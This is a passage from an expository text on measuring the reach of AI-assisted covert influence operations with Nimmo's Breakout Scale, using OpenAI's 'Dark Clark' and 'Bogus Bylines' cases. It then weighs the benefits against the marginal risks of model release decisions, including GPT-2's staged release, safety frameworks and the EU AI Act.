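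A few real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute at conferences and when submitting articles. OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the institute or to the users in Russia. These representatives may have known who was behind the institute, or believed they were working for a genuine think tank. Records of who pays for the website and who logs in to edit it might answer the question, but a company that only hosts a chatbot would not normally have those records.

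## Measuring how far a campaign reached

Identifying who runs a campaign does not show whether anybody paid attention to it. Investigators can seldom measure from outside whether it changed opinions, and they rarely know what the operators wanted. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) gives the example of two opposing rallies that the Internet Research Agency secretly organised in Houston in May 2016. One invitation encouraged people to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, about 60 people turned out against them, and nobody was hurt. Outsiders don't know the agency's aim, so they can't tell whether it was pleased with the turnout or disappointed that there was no violence.

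Nimmo proposed a scale that measures how far a message spreads rather than whether it changes people's minds. A message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and outsiders can often see it pass from one group to another. OpenAI, where Nimmo later worked, now uses the scale to rate the operations it exposes.

### Six categories

| Category | How far the messages have spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
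| One | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes in 2017 and died within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further on any of them | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network on three platforms whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
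| Four | Mainstream media | A 2017 Los Angeles Times article that embedded tweets from two Internet Research Agency accounts |
| Five | A celebrity or politician who repeats the message | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake, a claim that the Kremlin also spread |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, whose chairwoman resigned after the leaks |

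An operation begins at an insertion point, the community or person the operators first give the message to. It moves up the scale when someone outside the operation carries the message to a new audience, which Nimmo calls a breakout. If a genuine activist retweets a troll's meme to a different community, the operation moves from Category One to Two. It can reach Three when other users copy its material to new platforms and communities there take it up, and Four when a newspaper quotes it.

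People can spread a campaign's message without agreeing with it. In 2017, British tabloids reported an anti-Muslim tweet from an Internet Research Agency account. Their coverage was mostly hostile to the tweet, but it introduced the account to a much larger audience.

Category Six differs from the others because a call for violence is enough to qualify, even if hardly anyone sees it. Nimmo places the Houston rallies there because investigators who had found the plan in advance would have needed to act at once.

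Each rating describes one moment, so it can go out of date. The Internet Research Agency was at Category Six in late 2016, but by October 2019 it was working mostly on one platform with limited breakout. OpenAI has also revisited its earlier rating of a Russian operation it calls "Stop News".

### Why large numbers mislead

Journalists and researchers more often count views, followers or likes. According to press reports, up to 126 million Americans may have seen the Internet Research Agency's material on Facebook between January 2015 and August 2017. Nimmo accepts this as proof of a big operation but not as a measure of impact. The figure leaves out Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, and it doesn't show how often each person saw the material or how much fake accounts had boosted it. Adding up totals across platforms would not fix this. The agency also posted over 9 million tweets, but more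 of them were in Russian than in English, so that total is a poor measure of its effect on Americans.

Follower counts can be even less informative, because operators can take over an account that already has an audience, as those behind "Kenya Watchtower" apparently did. Any followers left over from when the page was called "Farmtown5" had presumably not signed up for Kenyan politics, and some may never have been real people. Reporting the page's follower count as its reach would therefore partly measure how many followers the previous owner had attracted.

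Real engagement can also come from people who already agree. In the summer of 2017, a Saudi royal adviser repeatedly tweeted hashtags against Qatar, which drew high traffic. Most of the people who shared them already supported the Saudi government, judging by their profiles.

View counts are more useful for comparing accounts within one operation. In "Fish Food", OpenAI's name for the Rybar case in its February 2026 report, posts from one generated batch drew tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending on which account published them. The same model wrote all of them for the same user, so the quality of the writing probably explains little of the difference. The sample is small, and some of the views may not have come from people, but few cases separate the effect of the text from that of the account so well.

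### Most operations stay near the bottom

OpenAI concluded in its first report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), that its services had not significantly increased any operation's audience. Later cases mostly fit that pattern. Johnson writes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) that OpenAI has rated few campaigns above Category One or Two. The company put the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts of June 2026 at Category One and the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category Three.

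These ratings partly reflect when OpenAI stepped in. An operation that loses its accounts in its second month might have reached a higher rating by its twelfth. But the operators of the Burke Institute had been working for over a year, and their typical posts still had few readers despite their fluent English.

In October 2026 OpenAI published two cases that had gone much further. It rated a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", at Category Five and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines", at Category Four.

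### "Dark Clark"

The Russian operators worked across Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there and partly to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They ran the Social Research Center, which had a fictitious leader, Mia Clark, and presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora and on India's relations with Latin America.

People did most of the centre's work. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators used the Clark identity to hire, pay and direct researchers, and that OpenAI found more than 60 articles published by the centre. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently in good faith. Because the Russians discussed the centre's wage scales and whom to hire and fire, OpenAI inferred that they controlled it and were not just watching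 it.

The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign content. They did use ChatGPT to translate and edit material, and to produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings.

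The best evidence of reach comes from the operation's hoaxes.

| Hoax | Public response |
|---|---|
| Emails from a fake education authority told schools in Peru to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera | Reports in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament |
| A TikTok video claimed that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine | A report by Lupa Media in March 2026 that the claim was false |
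| In a fake recording, an employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz | An official denial by the Bolivian government |

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) attributes the rating to the Peruvian hoax. Bandera led a movement for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Some Ukrainians admire him, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators reported that several schools had followed the instructions and sent back photographs. The Peruvian outlet Extra independently reported one such event, and a Polish news report then covered it. After that report, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

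The message passed from a school to the press in two countries and then to a politician, which fits Category Five. The school events were staged to create a news story, and the politician only proposed a policy, although one could argue that the schools' concrete action supports Category Six. In describing the scale, Nimmo warns that an idea can still be rejected after a politician repeats it.

The two other responses support the rating less directly. A denial shows that officials had noticed the rumour and considered it worth answering. Bolivia had anti-government protests that May, and a government facing protests might answer a rumour about the water supply before many people had heard it. OpenAI also had to match each denial to the operation, and Johnson writes only that the fact-checks and denials "appear to be" responses to it.

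The operators' own reports are poor evidence of reach. OpenAI found that they sometimes claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. They also claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier investigators had linked that story to Politology, the successor to Wagner's influence branch. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology ran both operations or the operators were passing off somebody else's work as their own.

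### "Bogus Bylines"

The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and offered articles under their names to small and medium-sized publications, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or republished under these names in about a dozen online outlets. Antoniuk reports that the first appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a commercial firm acting for a client, but it could not identify the firm.

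ChatGPT was more involved in this campaign than in the Russian one. The operators used it to polish long articles, write pitches to editors, prepare internal reports and generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian. People still chose the outlets, and editors at some of them decided to publish.

The Category Four rating rests on those publications. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't measure how many people read the articles, which often drew few comments or reactions. The count also includes every article "published or republished", so one article on three sites counts three times.

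Some of these publications are doubtful cases of a breakout. One fake author posted on Daily Kos, an American political site, but in a community section where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts in advance, so the author did not have to get past an editor. The Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, is a stronger example. It published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News count cited by NPR.

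Even the stronger example might not qualify under Nimmo's original definition. For a breakout into traditional media, he counted only what is printed or broadcast by organisations whose main business is not online, such as newspapers and broadcasters. OpenAI evidently applies the category more loosely. This is reasonable in 2026, when many people get their news from websites, but it makes newer ratings somewhat hard to compare with those from 2020.

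### How much of the reach came from ChatGPT

"Dark Clark" is the highest-rated operation OpenAI has disclosed, but it used the model largely for office work, so its rating is not evidence that generated text spreads well. The hoax that earned the rating required a convincing email address, a list of schools and knowledge of what would offend Poles. Even if ChatGPT translated or corrected the emails, a competent Spanish speaker could have written them in an afternoon.

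The case that the model made a difference is slightly stronger for the fake recordings, because ChatGPT wrote scripts for some of them and the recordings did circulate. But listeners heard a voice rather than reading a text, and a person could easily have written a short speech for a water company employee. If the operators used voice-cloning software, there would be a better case for blaming that than ChatGPT.

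In "Bogus Bylines", editors at legitimate outlets accepted the text. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians language that sounded authentic enough to publish. He thought such an operation "would have struggled a lot more with" this a few years earlier.

That is plausible, but Iranian operators had already reached Category Four without language models. Nimmo's examples include "Endless Mayfly", which set up a fake website with a false story about Qatar's preparations for the World Cup. Reuters briefly reported the story. That was one short-lived success, compared with almost 100 articles in about 15 months, so ChatGPT may have made the success repeatable. It more likely did this by removing the need for a writer with excellent English than by increasing output. A single human writer could produce 100 articles in 15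 months, which is fewer than seven a month, or about one per invented journalist.

### Is distribution still the bottleneck?

Nimmo argued in 2024 that AI does not solve the problem of distribution. This fitted OpenAI's cases at the time, because none of the operations relied only on generated content and none had gained much of an audience from it. The evidence from 2026, including "Fish Food", mostly supports the argument too. OpenAI compared the campaigns in its October report and found that planting stories in established media seemed to reach more people than posting through fake social media accounts.

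"Bogus Bylines" offers a closer comparison, because the same operators used the same model to write both articles and social media comments. Editors published the articles, but the comments drew relatively few likes, views or replies. Articles and comments differ in many ways, which might explain the different results. But if an operation mainly needed fluent writing, the comments would probably have done better.

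The opposing view is that AI now helps operators build trusted institutions, which are themselves a means of distribution. OpenAI made this argument about the Burke Institute. It considered the institute's infrastructure more significant than its audience because the operators could have expanded that infrastructure over time. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, similarly focused on the reputations the institute had borrowed.

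So far AI has contributed rather little to these front organizations. The Burke Institute took most of its articles from real scholars, and the Social Research Center paid researchers to write its own. OpenAI compared the center with a Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet in 2020, before language models were widely available. It wrote that the two October operations closely resembled complex ones from "the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

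Language models could still matter by making a front easier to manage. A Russian manager who speaks no Spanish can use a model to read a researcher's draft, answer a question about pay and summarise the week for Moscow. This might let a smaller team run a front, or let one team run several. Nobody has published staffing figures that would test this. OpenAI called the Social Research Center the most complex front of its kind that it had disrupted in two and a half years, which suggests that such projects remain rare.

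Nimmo's view currently has better support, except with editors who judge a stranger mainly by how well the pitch is written. In those cases, better text directly improves distribution. It would help much less with an editor who insists on a video call or checks the author's work history.

Cheap text could also increase reach through the number of attempts. Suppose each planted story has an independent 1% chance that a politician picks it up. The chance that at least one of *n* stories succeeds is

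1 − 0.99ⁿ

An operation's rating depends on its furthest breakout, so operators who can make more attempts have a better chance of a high rating. Suppose, as an invented example, that each story independently has a 1% chance of reaching Category Five. The chance that at least one does is about 10% with 10 stories and about 63% with 100, even if the stories don't improve. Real stories from one operation would not be independent, because journalists who catch one fake may look for others.

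### What a rating leaves out

Nimmo designed the scale to estimate potential impact, and a high category doesn't mean that a campaign changed anyone's mind or had a larger audience. A single politician's response put "Dark Clark" above "Bogus Bylines", though the almost 100 Iranian articles may have had more readers in total. The categories also aren't evenly spaced, so averaging them or calling a Four twice as serious as a Two makes no sense.

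Some operators don't want a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works well for campaigns that try to go viral but poorly for those that don't need wide exposure. It cites a case from April 2025 in which Anthropic found a company using Claude to run fake social media personas for paying clients. Anthropic suggested also measuring such operations by how well the personas build relationships and become part of a community. A campaign whose persona spends a year befriending 40 local activists might never leave Category One. The paper proposes a framework that also covers conversations between individuals and AI systems.

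Gradual loss of trust is just as hard to rate. Residents of La Paz who heard the fake recording and then the denial may have correctly concluded that their water was safe, but they may also be slower to believe the next official announcement or real leak. The researchers who took jobs at the Social Research Center in good faith have to explain why they worked there, and experts who gave them interviews may refuse the next unknown researcher who calls. These changes don't appear as a single breakout, and detecting them would take repeated surveys over several years.

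Investigators can only rate the operations they find. In this case, according to Linvill, the operators were using AI to save themselves work and got caught partly as a result. The school event, the TikTok video and the water rumour had been public for months, but nobody had publicly tied those campaigns to Russia. If the operators had written the reports to their superiors without AI, the campaigns might still look like unrelated local hoaxes, and OpenAI's highest rating so far might still be a Four.

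## Weighing the benefits and deciding on release

After estimating how much harm a model might do, a developer still has to decide whether the model is useful enough to justify the risk. OpenAI's full report on GPT-2 listed uses that people had already found for the smaller versions. Deep TabNine suggested ways to complete a programmer's line of code. Researchers at Grammarly, a writing software company, studied how well such models correct grammar. Doc Product, which its author called a proof of concept, answered medical questions.

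The list showed that GPT-2 had uses, but not how much they helped people. Nobody had counted the hours that Deep TabNine saved or checked whether people who consulted Doc Product made better decisions. Researchers have since measured the effects of all three uses with much stronger models. We can't infer from their results how useful GPT-2 was in 2019, but they show how misleading a list of uses can be.

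### Programming

Early trials of coding assistants were encouraging. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a trial in which programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a JavaScript task 55.8% faster than a control group. In another, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, the average gain was 26%, with most of the improvement among junior developers.

Both results may overstate the benefit. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that the JavaScript task was a very basic web server, which resembles much of the code that models learn from. Field trials often count units of output, such as lines of code or submitted changes, which can increase just because programmers write longer code or split their work into smaller pieces.

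Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed a trial to avoid both problems. They first had 16 experienced developers list 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%.

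The trial used tools from early 2025 and developers who knew their code extremely well, so it doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general. Its more lasting lesson is that people can be wrong about whether a tool helps them.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who returned from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. For new recruits the estimate was 4% faster, and that interval also included zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. As assistants improve, researchers will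 find it harder to recruit people willing to work without AI, so this kind of trial works worst when the benefit is large.

Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's own estimates. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median worker reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a minor dataset. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

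The wider literature has the same pattern. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, collected 167 reported effects of coding assistants on productivity. About 71% of the effects based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 54.5% of those measured objectively. Coding assistants probably save programmers a good deal of time by now, since they are far better than those in the 2025 trial, but the best experiments can't establish how much.

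### Writing

Correcting text has become one of the most common uses of chatbots. In a sample of ChatGPT conversations from 2024 and 2025, about 28% of messages concerned writing, and more than half of those asked the model to edit, critique or translate text the user supplied. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Programming made up a small share, but these figures leave out the separate tools that many programmers use.

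In the best-known experiment on writing, from 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. The tasks were short and self-contained, like the JavaScript one, so the results may also overstate the tool's benefits.

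*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment in which half of about 6,000 office workers received an AI tool built into their email and document software. Workers who used it spent less time on email and seemed to finish documents moderately faster, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. Saving time on email is a benefit, but its value depends on how workers use that time, which is harder to measure.

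Benefit and harm are also most closely connected in writing. Writing a press release for a company takes the same skill as writing one for a fake think tank, and a service that corrects an immigrant's job application can also remove the errors that give away a foreign propagandist. A developer can't remove this ability from a model without losing the benefit, so the developer can only try to treat users differently according to what they are doing.

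### Medical answers

People also often ask chatbots about health. *SymptomAI* (2026) cites an analysis of one chatbot platform in which over a quarter of the conversations where people sought personal guidance were about health and wellness.

Models do very well on medical exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also help the general public, with 1,298 participants in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

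When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of up to about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do.

The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Only about a third of the models' suggestions were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

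Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions of most users* notes that a study with these findings dates from 2024 and that models have improved since. It is uncertain how much that improvement helps. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, asked 22 ChatGPT models whether each of 45 cases needed emergency care, ordinary care or no care. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests affects how often models seem to fail, so a score on written cases may overstate or understate how well a model does in conversation.

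High scores on newer tests don't settle the matter either. In May 2026, researchers asked five public chatbots patients' questions about blood vessel disease and surgery. Of the 110 answers, 107 received the top mark for agreement with medical guidelines. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* warns that this does not show the answers are safe for patients to act on, partly because so many received the top mark. Many of the answers were also hard to read.

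Trained users get much more from the same kind of tool. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Those with the model found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a good answer, so the benefit of a medical model depends heavily on who uses it.

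Careful design and supervision may help ordinary patients too. In a study at a Boston clinic, 98 patients described their symptoms to a Google chatbot before seeing a doctor. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors watched every conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, but corrected or added to as many as six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that patients were better off.

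Fierce Pharma describes a survey in which 36% of AI users had decided against seeking medical care because of a chatbot's advice. This may have spared many of them an unnecessary appointment and led others to ignore a serious illness, so we can't tell from the figure alone whether to count it as a benefit or a harm.

### Added benefit and marginal risk

The control group in the medical experiment had access to search engines, and a release decision should likewise compare a new model with the tools people already have. People who can't use the new model will use an older one, a competitor's or none, and many of them, including propagandists, will still get some of the benefit. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define the marginal risk of a release as the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. They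 found that most research on the misuse of open models had not measured it.

A release is justified if its added benefit is greater than its marginal risk:

case for release = (benefit with the model − benefit without it) − (harm with the model − harm without it)

The benefits and harms of releasing a model both depend on what existing models already offer. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) used choice experiments to estimate that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. That figure compares having all generative AI with having none, so it is little help in estimating the benefit of releasing one more model. Similarly, blaming a new model for every fake article written with it overstates its harm when propagandists could have used an older model.

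OpenAI was more inclined to follow the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because readers found the full model's stories only slightly more credible. This was an argument about added risk, though the survey behind it was too small to rule out a larger difference. But if the full model wrote only slightly better, its added benefit to programmers and writers was probably small too, and nobody had measured that benefit.

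Other developers' models further reduced both the risk and the benefit of releasing the full-size GPT-2. In its August 2019 update, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently graduated from Brown University, released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Salesforce released a slightly larger model, CTRL, in September. By November, anyone, including propagandists, could already download a model of this size.

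The official release still offered some benefit, mainly for research. OpenAI published the weights partly to help people detect GPT-2's output, and a detector is easier to build with the actual model than with an imitation. OpenAI also released its own detector, while acknowledging that propagandists could use it to practise evading detection. The case for release in November was therefore fairly good, though the benefits and risks were both small.

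If others can replicate a model, releasing it brings less added benefit as well as less marginal risk. The common argument that a developer may as well release such a model is therefore incomplete. Suppose a model would bring $100,000 of added benefit and $40,000 of added harm each month until someone else releases an equal one. Releasing it is worth $720,000 if that takes a year and $60,000 if it takes a month, so faster replication makes the decision less important without changing which choice is better.

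The release decision can depend on who is able to replicate the model. A state agency can easily spend $50,000 on a private copy, but a student who wants to study bias usually can't. If propagandists already have copies, withholding the model deprives honest users of its benefits and prevents little harm. Withholding GPT-2 was most likely to stop amateur trolls and honest researchers, and OpenAI had seen little technical skill among the trolls.

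Judging each release only by its marginal risk can also hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose that ten models in a row each reduce the cost of a propaganda campaign by 7%. Each developer can fairly say that its model adds little to what was already available, yet together the ten models cut the cost by more than half (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). A developer should therefore also compare its model with what was available at a fixed earlier date.

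### The dispute of 2019

Much more was uncertain in February 2019, when OpenAI first withheld the full model, and researchers disagreed sharply about the decision. Some thought the danger was exaggerated. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked on Twitter that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also worked at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science by making its results hard to reproduce.

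The scientific objection is more serious, because without the weights outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims about the model or examine it for bias. OpenAI partly solved this by sharing the model with chosen partners, but scrutiny by examiners the company picks is less independent than scrutiny open to anyone. The delay also favoured rich companies, which could afford to train their own copy.

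Hugh Zhang argued in the online magazine The Gradient that openness could protect the public. People have learned to distrust photographs because everyone knows about Photoshop, and they might learn to distrust text in the same way if they could try the model themselves. But readers need to distrust the right texts, and more general suspicion could also do harm. In the experiment on Russian and Ukrainian news described earlier, people considered only 57% of the real items mostly or completely real.

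The better argument from supporters of OpenAI's decision was that developers would eventually build a dangerous model and should practise caution before then. This argument did not depend on GPT-2 itself being very dangerous. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had tried to replicate the full model and planned to publish his version, changed his mind in mid-2019 for this reason. He still doubted that GPT-2 was much of a threat, but did not want to make it normal for one person to override another group's safety decision.

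Others adopted similar policies. According to OpenAI's August update, the software company Hugging Face decided against releasing the large GPT-2 model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of their news generator, Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. The precedent clearly influenced some developers in 2019, though it did not stop Gokaslan and Cohen.

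No fake news campaigns using GPT-2 are known to have followed, as the sceptics would have predicted, but OpenAI's monitoring was too weak for this to prove them right. The staged release itself did fairly little harm, since it delayed the full model by nine months. However, people may take the next warning less seriously if the first one seems to have been a false alarm. The precedent also gave companies a respectable reason to keep profitable models to themselves. OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons for hosting GPT-3 instead of releasing it, and outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more.

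### Who is harmed, and whether the release can be undone

Adding up benefits and harms hides that they often fall on different people. Suppose a release saves a million programmers $50 each, or $50 million in total. Suppose also that propagandists use the model to impersonate 500 dissidents, each of whom suffers harm worth $20,000, or $10 million in total. The release has a net benefit of $40 million, but the dissidents didn't agree to the exchange, and the programmers won't compensate them.

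The residents of La Paz who heard a fake recording about their water supply didn't choose to take a risk, as someone does who asks a model for medical advice, and many may never have used ChatGPT. People who speak less common languages may be especially exposed, because the cost of translation used to protect them from foreign campaigns and detectors can be very unreliable in their languages. They also benefit from better translation, so withholding it from them isn't the answer. A developer can test its safeguards in those languages before release and ask the people who speak them which harms worry them most. It can also give harm to bystanders more weight than an equal loss to its own customers, who accepted the risk and can stop using the product.

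Whether a mistake can be corrected matters too. A company can withdraw a hosted model, but once people have downloaded the weights of an open one, it can't get them back. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of producing a net benefit of $10 million a year and a 10% chance of causing a net harm of $60 million a year, and that it will be used for five years. Suppose also that a year of hosting or private study would reveal which is true.

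- Releasing the weights immediately is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 300 = $15 million on average.
- Hosting the model and withdrawing it after a year if it proves harmful is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 60 = $39 million.
- Studying it privately for a year, then releasing the weights only if it is harmless, is worth 0.9 × 40 = $36 million.

All three options have a positive average, so a developer that asks only whether the benefits exceed the harms would approve any of them. Irreversible release is by far the worst because a bad outcome would last all five years.

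The advantage of waiting depends on how much the study reveals. If a year of study would expose only one in five harmful models, the third option is worth 36 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 240 ≈ $17 million, barely more than releasing immediately. The staged release of GPT-2 had this problem, because the months between releases produced useful studies by OpenAI's partners but little information about actual misuse. The example also assumes that hosting gives users the full benefit, but some research requires the weights.

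### Persuasion in safety frameworks and European law

Large developers now set out in advance which abilities would stop or restrict a release, in documents usually called safety frameworks. They disagree about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, made persuasion one of four tracked risks, and a model still rated "high" on any of them after safeguards could not be released. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and now reserves the framework for severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on political campaigning and lobbying, its guidelines for how models behave, and investigations of misuse.

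Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction. In September 2025 it added a harmful manipulation threshold to its framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework is easier to defend for hosted models than for open-weight ones, because usage rules and investigations work only where the developer can see what people do. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. Existing open models already came close to the fine-tuned version on most of the biological tests, and this comparison gave a direct estimate of marginal risk. Because persuasion had been dropped, OpenAI did not run the equivalent test for propaganda. Such a test would have been worthwhile,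 since training for persuasion had made an open model with only 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

European rules require more. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code places particular emphasis on influence over many exchanges and on people who don't realise they are being influenced. The emphasis on exchanges fits the evidence that conversations persuade more than articles do.

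Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused, but the AI Act applies to all of them. The safety chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by how much computation was used to train them. The small persuasive model described above would fall far below that threshold. The rules therefore deal better with a powerful chatbot than with a small model that a propagandist has adapted at home.

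### Choices between full release and none

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later described release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. The main options differ in what outsiders can do with the model and how much control the developer keeps.

| Option | What outsiders can do | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Read what the developer publishes | Full control |
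| Sharing with partners | Study the model under a contract | Choice of partners, but copies can leak |
| Hosted chatbot | Ask questions | Logs, filters, bans and withdrawal |
| Hosted API | Build products, sometimes fine-tune | The same, plus checks on customers |
| Downloadable weights | Run and alter the model in private | A licence that is hard to enforce |
| Weights, code and training data | Rebuild the model and study how it was made | Almost none |

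A developer can also move through these options over time. For hosted models, staged release now usually means giving more and more people access to one model. Unlike with GPT-2, early users test the same model that everyone else will get.

Sharing a model's weights with partners can lead to an unintended open release. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. A developer that could not accept an open release should keep the weights on its own servers and let partners study the model there.

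Hosted access also lets a company set limits aimed at propaganda. The company could let anyone ask for a political article but require identification from customers who generate thousands of political posts a day, or it could review requests to fine-tune a model on one party's messages. These limits would not affect most users, but they would burden legitimate campaigns and advocacy groups. They would also do little against the Russian operators who used ChatGPT mainly for office work.

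The best choice depends on where the new model differs from those already available. Suppose an open-weight model writes English no better than existing models but is the first open model to write fluent Kazakh. Releasing it would add little for English-language propagandists, and most of the added benefit and marginal risk would be in Kazakhstan. The developer could first offer it there as a hosted service, with Kazakh-speaking investigators looking for misuse, and publish the weights once it knows more about the risk.
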